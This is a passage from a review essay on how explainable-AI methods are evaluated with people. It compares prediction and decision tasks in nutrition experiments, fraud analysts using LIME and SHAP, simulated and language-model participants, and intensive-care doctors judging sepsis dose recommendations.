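This is plausible, but the researchers asked about mental demand only in the prediction experiment and did not report how long anyone spent on an explanation. The results also fit a simpler account. People making decisions overlooked more mistakes with ingredient lists, and they may have trusted the lists more for that reason alone, since someone who overlooks a mistake has no reason to trust the AI less. People making predictions knew the true fat content, and they noticed faulty examples about as often as faulty lists. The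 simpler account doesn't explain why people making decisions overlooked more mistakes with lists, and skipping could be the reason.

Buçinca and colleagues found some support for their account by accident. They asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred examples, as in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them.

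Eleven people are too few to establish this. If people in general were evenly divided, there would still be about an 11% chance that eight or more out of 11 preferred examples. The students also differed from the online participants in education, and they worked in a laboratory. Although many of them said mistakes were easier to spot with examples, they followed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw examples, the opposite of what happened online. Studying the explanations more closely should have helped them catch more mistakes.

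Thinking aloud is a common study method, but it may change how people behave. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), for instance, people thought aloud while they predicted incomes or classified biographies with two types of explanation. Such a study can show how people reason about an explanation once they attend to it, but it may overstate how often they attend to explanations.

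In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people skip explanations by measuring what they learned. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, and participants had help only with the second. Anyone who had thought about the explanation should have done better on the third question than on the first.

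The researchers scored learning on a scale where 1 means closing the whole gap between the first score and a perfect one. When people saw an explanation without a recommendation, they scored 0.34, compared with 0.14 on questions where they were only told whether they were right. When they saw a recommendation with the explanation, they scored 0.21, which was not significantly different from the 0.19 they scored on that experiment's comparison questions. So people seem to have processed the explanation only when they had to work out the answer from it.

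The researchers tested the two kinds of help in separate experiments, so they did not compare them directly. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the other. The simulated AI was always right, although participants had read that it sometimes made mistakes. The experiments therefore can't show whether people who see only an explanation would cope with a wrong explanation.

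Gajos and Mamykina's result also casts doubt on the contrast between predicting and deciding. Everyone in their experiments was making a decision, and the important change was whether the AI's answer was on the screen. Buçinca and colleagues' two tasks also differed in this way. A visible answer may be what allows people to skip the explanation, whatever their goal. If so, people who decide without seeing the AI's answer should treat explanations much as people do in a prediction task.

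### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it.

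On questions where the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its advice at once and 27% for people who used the three designs. People who had the AI's advice did best on these questions with the designs they trusted and liked least. Across all questions, however, the three designs made no difference (57% compared with 56%).

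The researchers infer that prediction tasks probably give over-optimistic results, because predicting strongly pushes people to think about the AI. This is an extrapolation, since their study did not include a prediction task. Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, in which people decided first and learned nothing extra from the explanations, also complicates the inference. Deciding first may reduce over-reliance by making people stick to their own judgement, without making them think harder about the AI's reasons.

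### How much this says against simple tests

Buçinca and colleagues call their decision task the "actual" task and class it as application-grounded, since the participants were people for whom such a system might be intended. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires domain experts, and the task was otherwise as artificial as the prediction task. Both were online tasks that took 10 minutes and 7 minutes on average. Paid participants looked at photographs of meals, without eating the meals or changing their diet, and a simulated AI gave the answers.

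The study therefore compares two goals at about the same level of realism. Its results support asking participants for decisions when the real users will make decisions, but not replacing lay people with dietitians or a simulated AI with a working one, because the study didn't vary the participants' expertise or the type of AI. A decision task can be just as simple and well controlled as a prediction task, as the experiment on insulin decisions shows.

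The study is imperfect even as a comparison of goals. Participants received $2 for predicting and $5 for deciding, and the researchers recruited them separately for the two tasks instead of assigning them at random. The explanations also differed slightly, because only those in the decision task indicated the AI's answer.

The largest problem is that the people making predictions, and only they, saw the true fat content. The researchers included it so that the task would measure understanding of the AI rather than knowledge of nutrition. But the task did not force anyone to study the explanations. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, a participant who ignored every explanation and answered from the true fat content would have predicted 75% of its answers, more than the 64% that people achieved. Participants predicted only about 40% of the AI's wrong answers, fewer than they would have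 by guessing, as one would expect if many relied on the true figure.

According to Baer and colleagues, predicting better than chance shows that people have learned something about the AI's rule only if they can't rely on knowledge of the subject or visual intuition. Their abstract graphs met this condition, unlike the meals. Baer and colleagues also dropped two standard questionnaire items that assume people know how to use the model or how accurate it is, because people who only predict its output know neither. Trust ratings from the meal predictions have a similar weakness, because people rated their trust in an AI to assess food after a task that never asked them to rely on it.

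Prediction accuracy was the same for both styles, and overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly, so the accuracy results did not reverse. The advantage of examples appeared only when the researchers separately analyzed the decisions where the AI was wrong. A researcher who had only the prediction scores, or who averaged all the decisions, would have missed it.

People preferred examples in the prediction task and ingredient lists in the decision task. Examples were more useful for catching the AI's mistakes, so a designer with that goal would have done better to follow the preferences from the prediction task. This may be a coincidence, but it makes the study stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against prediction tasks.

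### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Later studies support the warning about preferences, with some exceptions. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people scored higher with explanations they could act on, but ratings in the final survey did not differ between these explanations, placebo explanations and no explanations. Researchers using only the survey would have missed the improvement. Fraud analysts have shown the opposite pattern, becoming more confident when given explanations but making no better decisions.

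*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) asked 30 people to use three kinds of explanation. People did not perform best with the kind they preferred. But explanations in ordinary language, the most popular kind overall, led to better performance than maps of important features. So a group's average preference may sometimes be a useful guide to performance even when an individual's preference is not.

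Preferences still matter because people may refuse to use a system they dislike. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation will be popular should ask people, preferably after they have used it for its intended task.

The advantage of examples may also be specific to the meal task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Adding explanations to an AI's advice improved performance by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations, and examples did not differ significantly from other types of explanation. However, Haag measured overall accuracy, on which the two styles did not differ in the meal experiment either. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish whether examples generally help people catch an AI's mistakes.

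### How long people look at explanations

Researchers can more easily test whether people skip explanations if they record time or eye movements. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* while trying to compare formats of explanation. They had assumed that participants would read the explanations.

The 283 people in the analysis each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of grades and other data, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw no explanation, while each of the others saw one in the form of coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a text.

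In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid a test in one explanation, which told the reader to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

Spillner and colleagues first took this as a sign of carelessness, but the other results suggest that people were trying. Accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and final choices made in under two seconds were no less accurate than slower ones. The hidden test was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw it. People generally made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. The 87% therefore probably overstates how often people ignore an explanation when they have a reason to read it.

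People given text explanations spent about four times as long on the final choice as people given none, but the extra time didn't necessarily lead to better judgement. They were also more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read texts switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so the texts persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. The format may not be responsible, because the text and bar chart groups were in a second round of the study, which used a different AI model.

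Other measurements of time are inconsistent. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), people took no meaningfully longer with a prediction and an explanation than with a prediction alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations raised the median time on a page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds among 128 people, but in a second sample of 63 people the rise was at least 80% in every scenario. These times include entering ratings, so they only roughly measure reading time.

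Eye tracking can show what people look at during that time. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) recorded the gaze of 277 people using a recommender system. Explanations that covered both single recommendations and the system as a whole improved understanding. In a statistical model, visual attention accounted for part of this improvement. But the researchers did not control how long anyone looked, so greater interest may have led some people both to look longer and to understand more.

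Explanations can also draw people's attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations gave a larger share of their attention to the AI's advice and a smaller share to the shift plan. The researchers think this means people had less need to check the plan by eye, but it could also mean that they checked less than they should have. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern that explanations in chatbots' answers may make people less inclined to examine the sources.

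An explanation that directs people to the evidence might avoid this. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 people with clinical training look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI gave wrong advice on six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which region to inspect and what to look for.

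When the advice was wrong, people who had the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds versus 4.3) and rejected more of the wrong advice (56.5% versus 51.2%). Han and colleagues do not treat the higher rejection rate as evidence of better diagnosis, and they caution that looking back and forth may reflect uncertainty as well as checking.

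Doctors, like crowd workers in a hurry, can pay little extra attention to explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care doctors looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice. They didn't look more at the explanations that came with the unsafe advice. But none of these eye-tracking studies compared the task of predicting an AI's answer with the task of making a decision. Researchers could test Buçinca and colleagues' account by randomly assigning people to one of the two meal tasks, showing or hiding the AI's answer in the decision task, and recording how long they look at the same explanations.

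## Fraud detection in one company

The meal experiments varied the participants' goal but still used lay people, photographs and a simulated AI. Two experiments on fraud detection were much closer to ordinary work. In both, professional analysts reviewed real orders from an online merchant, with scores from the model the merchant was using. The two experiments had the same analysts, merchant and explanation methods, and several researchers worked on both. Yet the second paper's conclusion about explanations was much more negative.

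The merchant's model scores each order's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and declines orders above 617, so the analysts mostly see the uncertain ones in between. They can look at the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card.

The researchers tested LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, three methods that score how much each input influenced the model's output. For each order, the analysts saw the six most influential inputs, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

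### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues showed three analysts only the details of each order in the first stage, added the model's score in the second, and added an explanation in the third. About half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

The analysts were right 62% of the time with the order details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with an explanation, depending on the method. They took 45 seconds per order with the score, compared with 60 without it. Jesus and colleagues concluded that the model's information made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations slightly reduced the loss of accuracy.

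The evidence that explanations helped is weak. No method improved accuracy significantly compared with the score alone. The observed gain was between 5 and 9 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen the number of orders to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a true gain of the size they observed. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say it was not.

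The harm from the score may also be smaller than it looks. The published percentages imply that 46% of the orders in the first stage were fraudulent and 53% in the second. The analysts approved most orders, including most of the fraudulent ones, so a batch with more fraud would have lowered their accuracy even without the score. With equal shares of fraud in both stages, accuracy would have dropped by about 7 points instead of 11.

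The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their inputs in common, and even the most similar pair, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, shared only 53%. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used just 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in almost 90% of them. Perhaps because of this repetition, the analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster.

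### What the second experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and counted the cost of mistakes. They also used 500 orders in each condition, compared with 200 or 300 in the first experiment. They asked about confidence in every condition and interviewed the analysts afterwards.

Two new conditions served as controls. In one, the explanation listed randomly chosen inputs. In the other, it listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4.

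### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a merchant loses more from some than from others. The researchers therefore used a measure called Percent Dollar Regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought. With the values they chose, the formula is

regret = (0.8 × *B* + 3 × *F*) / (4 × *L*)

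Here *B* is the dollar value of the legitimate orders that analysts blocked, *F* is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and *L* is the value of all legitimate orders. The three numbers come from the merchant's data and from conversations with the analysts:

- **A legitimate sale is worth 4 per dollar.** The merchant gets 1 from the sale itself and an expected 3 from the customer's later purchases.
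- **Blocking a legitimate sale costs 0.8 per dollar.** The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale, since the customer may try another card, and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. That gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- **Approving fraud costs 3 per dollar.** The merchant loses the goods, returns the money and pays a fee. It may also attract more fraud and face penalties from card processors.

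Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100 each, eight legitimate and two fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 4 × $800 = $3,200. If she makes one mistake, her accuracy is 90% whichever order she gets wrong, but her regret depends on the type of mistake. Blocking a legitimate order costs the merchant $80, so regret is 80 / 3,200 = 2.5%. Approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant $300, so regret is 300 / 3,200, or about 9.4%.

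The paper gives the cost of approving fraud as −3, but with that number in the printed formula, approving a fraudulent order would reduce regret. The researchers evidently used 3 in their calculations. If all orders had the same value, the error rates they report for analysts who saw the score would give a regret of about 9.1% with 3, close to the published 8.9%, and a negative regret with −3.

The choice between accuracy and regret as a measure matters a lot when only 15% of orders are fraudulent. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, her regret would be about 13%, which is worse than theirs.

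The costs are partly guesswork, especially the 50% chance of losing a sale, which the researchers could not estimate from the merchant's data. They therefore recalculated regret with many other values, including fraud costs from 1 to 6. Regret did not differ significantly between conditions under any combination they tried.

### Faster with a score, slower with explanations

| Information shown | Accuracy, first experiment | Time, first | Accuracy, second experiment | Time, second | Regret, second |
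|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

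In the second experiment, the score cut the average decision time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds (*p* = 0.0001). It also raised accuracy by almost 6 points (*p* = 0.03), but regret hardly changed. With the score, analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraud, and missed fraud is the more expensive mistake.

Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the share of orders that analysts escalated. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order compared with the score alone, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. LIME's slowdown of about 6 seconds was not significant.

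The time saved by the score looks larger because the researchers added an assumed ten minutes for every escalated order, to allow for the senior colleague's work. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it, so this allowance accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Without it, the score reduces the average time only from about 44 to 38 seconds. Fewer escalations do save the merchant time, but how much depends on whether ten minutes is realistic. The slowdown from explanations depends less on the allowance. Without it, analysts still took about 10 seconds longer with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

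The analysts became more confident with explanations, although their decisions did not improve. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. LIME, which the analysts had liked least in the first experiment, now produced the highest confidence and the highest regret, though its regret did not differ significantly from that of the others.

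### Placebo explanations

The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos. They looked like genuine explanations but contained no useful reasons for the score, so the researchers could separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something extra on the screen.

Regret was about the same with placebos as with genuine explanations. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the placebos, because they rated the available information worse than when they had no explanation, even though they had the same order details and score in both cases. But they did not escalate more orders or make noticeably different decisions.

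Irrelevant explanations slowed analysts down about as much as genuine ones did, which suggests that the delay came from having more to read. Confidence rose only with genuine explanations. Analysts saw the irrelevant explanations last, when they had the most practice, so the earlier rise in confidence was probably not just a result of getting used to the task.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts were faster with random explanations than with TreeSHAP, and suggest that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. But without the ten-minute allowance for escalated orders, the times were nearly the same, about 49 seconds with random explanations and 48 with TreeSHAP, so the analysts were probably still reading the explanations.

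### Why the conclusions differed

Neither experiment found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved decisions. The effect of the score itself did reverse, lowering accuracy in the first experiment and raising it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as drastically different from the earlier one, and as evidence that seemingly trivial design choices can mislead researchers, but the two experiments agree more than this suggests on the value of explanations.

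The reversal appears in plain accuracy, so the new measure can't explain it. The fraud rate explains part of the difference between the experiments. If 15% of orders in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate orders, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the order details alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The 77% is almost the same as in the second experiment. So the artificial fraud rate made the analysts look much less accurate overall, and it made working without the model look better than working with explanations. But even after this correction, the score lowers accuracy by about 5 points in the first experiment, whereas it raised accuracy by almost 6 points in the second.

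The remaining difference could have several causes. Analysts who normally see little fraud may have approved too many orders when half were fraudulent. The option to escalate may have removed some of the hardest decisions. By the second experiment, the analysts had also practised with the score and the explanations. Chance may have contributed, since the drop in the first experiment was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers changed the other three factors together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. To find out, they would need to change one at a time, for example by giving the same analysts some batches with 50% fraud and others with 15%.

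### What realism cost

Only three analysts took part, because the merchant had no others. That was too few to assign different people to different conditions, so the researchers randomly assigned orders instead. This gives a fair comparison of how these three people worked under each condition, but it is weak evidence about other analysts and even weaker evidence about other professions, where explanations have helped in some experiments.

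The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed sequence, seeing the order details alone first, then the score, then the explanations. Some of the improvement with the score may therefore be due to practice. Practice should have made them faster, so it can't explain why the explanations slowed them down, but they may have needed time to get used to a new display.

The analysts regularly hear at work which of their decisions were wrong, but they received no such feedback in the experiment, so they couldn't learn when to trust an explanation. One analyst said that explanations would speed up the work once analysts trusted them. A longer experiment with feedback might have shown a benefit.

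The setting was not fully realistic either. The orders were from the past, so mistakes did not affect any customer or merchant. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than real reviewing, because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. At least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have at work, which may have exaggerated the delay.

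Finally, the lack of a significant difference in regret doesn't show that explanations had no effect. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. By a rough calculation from these intervals, TreeSHAP could have reduced regret by as much as 2.4 percentage points or increased it by as much as 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would eliminate about a quarter of the losses, which would matter to a merchant.

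LIME's higher regret may also have come from the orders. Martin and colleagues calculated that, without analysts, the merchant's model would have had a regret of 16.4% on the orders that analysts saw with LIME, compared with 10.2% to 13.3% on the other batches for which they give figures. The analysts probably had a harder batch with LIME, even though the researchers assigned the orders at random.

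An online experiment could have avoided most of these problems, but lay participants would not have known what an ordinary order looks like.

### Simulated users

Because experts are so scarce, some researchers have tried to replace participants with models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulated evaluation. In this method, researchers train a machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, together with the right answers. They then test it on new cases. If the model does better with one kind of explanation than with another, the first kind contains more information that is useful for the task.

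They compared these simulated users with people on three tasks. For the first, forward simulation, they used the human results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 20 people online per condition. Participants judged whether increasing a certain input would increase the model's output in one task, and whether a model's training data contained a systematic error in the other. The table gives the accuracy of the simulated users with the most training or the most data per case. Anchors is a method that produces rules, and a GAM is a model whose structure shows each input's separate effect.

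| Task | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
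| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulations matched the human results on the large differences. In both, LIME was clearly the best explanation for judging the effect of an increase, and clearly worse than SHAP and GAM for detecting faulty data. But the simulated users were much more accurate than people, and the small differences did not match. In the second task, the simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages were in the opposite order, although none of these small differences was significant.

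Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. This seems right, because a simulated user trained on 1,000 cases can find a pattern that a person would miss or be too busy to look for. Its success therefore shows only that the information is there. Its failure is more informative but not conclusive, because an expert may combine an explanation with knowledge that the model lacks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also considers it unrealistic for now to replace people with such simulations, since cognitive biases and other human factors affect decisions too.

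### Simulated fraud analysts

Martin and colleagues applied the method to the second fraud experiment. For each type of explanation, they trained a model on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that explanation. The simulated analysts' regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score alone. These differences were not significant, which matches the result for the real analysts.

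This agreement is weaker evidence for simulation than it sounds, because both experiments had wide margins of error. Two imprecise experiments will often both fail to find a difference, whether or not the simulation resembles people. The averages also agreed only partly. LIME was the worst of the three methods for both the simulated and the real analysts. But with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, the simulated analysts had lower regret than with the score alone, while the real analysts had slightly higher regret.

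The researchers also checked whether the simulations predicted which individual orders the analysts would judge fraudulent. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simulations scored between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the explanation. The merchant's fraud score alone did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73. So the simulations partly predicted which orders analysts would find suspicious, but there is no sign that they captured how analysts use explanations.

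Simulation was more useful for suggesting a new experiment. Martin and colleagues removed the order details and gave the simulated analysts only the score and the explanation. Regret rose from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading a good explanation instead of the whole order. The researchers also asked the real analysts which inputs they considered important. For fraudulent orders, TreeInterpreter's explanations matched their answers slightly better than LIME's. For legitimate orders, the analysts considered all the inputs similarly important, so a list of six might leave out some they want to check. Only a test with analysts could show whether the shorter display would work.

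### Language models in place of participants

Researchers can use a language model in place of a human participant by giving it the same instructions and questions, without any special training. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* with Celar and Byrne's experiment on apps that judged alcohol limits and the safety of chemicals. They ran seven language models and repeated the original statistical tests to see whether the models reproduced nine conclusions about how familiarity, the type of explanation and the combination of the two affected helpfulness ratings, predictions and confidence.

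The two best models reached six of the nine conclusions. The models generally did best on predictions and worst on confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data. If it was, some of the agreement could come from memorization.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a much broader test, giving adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models, including several released in 2026. They compared only the order in which people and models ranked the explanations, because earlier work suggested that models reproduce an experiment's main effects better than its exact averages. Agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). It ranged from 0.51 for people's willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for their interest in recommended films.

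An average of 0.65 is less impressive than it may seem, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, the scale has just four possible values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a random order gives a positive value half the time. Still, random orders would average zero, and all 14 models had positive averages across the five studies, so their orderings clearly reflected something about how people respond.

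Kenny and colleagues also explain when a model should rank explanations in the same order as human results do. Suppose people average 64% with one explanation and 61% with another. If a model's scores are 20 points too high for both, it still ranks them correctly. If they are 20 points too high for the first and 24 too high for the second, it reverses their order. In general, the ranking is correct when the model's errors differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Models are therefore least reliable at ranking two explanations that are almost equally good, which is often when researchers most need a test.

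This problem appears in the study with professionals, in which seventy healthcare workers had used different explanations to improve a model's training data. Average agreement was 0.57, but two of the most recent models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, scored −0.5, although their estimates were very uncertain. In another task, classifying biographies, the language models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their accuracy, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. They expect tests with language models to complement tests with people, not replace them.

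Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, went further and used only language models to write and read the explanations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained another model's predictions of a household's weekly electricity consumption. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, with and without the explanations. Their tasks included estimating how far off a prediction was and saying how it would change if the inputs changed.

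The written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the experiments. In one of them, some readers received a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. The rise was significant with the real explanation and just short of significance with the placebo (*p* = 0.051). The most worrying result came from an experiment in which the researchers distorted the inputs to make the predictions unreliable. The language models recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without a written explanation, but only 15% with one.

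In Lukassen and colleagues' study, as with the fraud analysts, explanations raised confidence without improving decisions. But the study had no human participants, so it did not measure agreement with people. Lukassen and colleagues call their results behavioural analogues of what happens in people and say studies with human users are the necessary next step. They cite Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as evidence that language models can stand in for human judges, but the models in the cited study resembled people least in their confidence.

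## Doctors and factory inspectors

The fraud experiments were realistic, but they had only three participants, whose decisions did not improve significantly with explanations. Researchers in medicine and manufacturing have recruited dozens of professionals for a single experiment, and some of those professionals performed better with explanations.

A group at Imperial College London ran two experiments on the same medical decision, one with patient cases on a screen and one at a simulated bedside. Both concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A badly wrong dose of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, so researchers can't simply mark each decision right or wrong.

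### Sepsis cases on a screen

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for the next hour. Each doctor saw 16 cases from real patients' records, including four for practice, on a display that resembled a hospital's record system. The information varied from case to case:

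- In the baseline condition, doctors saw only the patient's data.
- In the peer condition, they also saw what doses other doctors had given to similar patients.
- In the AI condition, they saw the data and the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, a model trained on 17,083 patients.
- In the explanation condition, they saw the same recommendation and the five features that had contributed most to it.

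Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information moved the dose from the baseline. The AI's recommendation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour. When doctors also saw an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml per hour. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without an explanation. These averages ignore direction, so they include some chance variation between doctors, but there is no sign in them that explanations made the advice more influential.

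As in the insulin experiment, the measure of influence combines good and bad advice, so it can't show whether explanations improved the decisions.

The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. From this, a doctor could learn why the model had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get a particular dose. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed advice that came with an explanation.

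### The same decision at a simulated bedside

The other experiment took place in a hospital's simulation suite, with a patient mannequin, a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 19 with usable eye-tracking data.

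Each doctor examined six simulated patients and prescribed doses. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves, making four safe and two extreme overdoses or underdoses. Doctors also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended dose automatically.

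The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. An experiment with a doctor alone at a screen would not have included this pressure from colleagues.

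The eye-tracking glasses counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (*p* = 0.002). For the explanations, the averages were 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect one reliably. The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or patient after unsafe advice. They may have recognised an extreme dose without needing to check anything.

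### What the simulator added and what it cost

| | Cases on a screen | Simulated bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86 | 38, of whom 19 had gaze data |
| Cases per doctor | 16, including 4 for practice | 6 |
| Average time per case | About 1.4 minutes | About 5.4 minutes |
| AI advice | From a working model | Written by the researchers |
| Explanations | One, in some cases | Four at once, in every case |
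| Main comparison | With and without AI or an explanation | Safe and unsafe advice |
| Main measures | Change in dose | Dose, stopping the AI, gaze |

The simulator let doctors examine a patient, talk to a nurse and ask for help. It reproduced competing demands less well. Doctors faced no time pressure and made one decision per patient instead of adjusting treatment as the patient responded. They also chose exact doses, whereas in ordinary work they usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drugs.

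The loss of gaze data may have biased the sample. Festor and colleagues see no evidence of this, but 55% of all the doctors were senior, compared with 32% of those with gaze data. About 15 of the 19 doctors without gaze data must therefore have been senior. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often (70% compared with 28%), so they may also have used the AI's screen differently.

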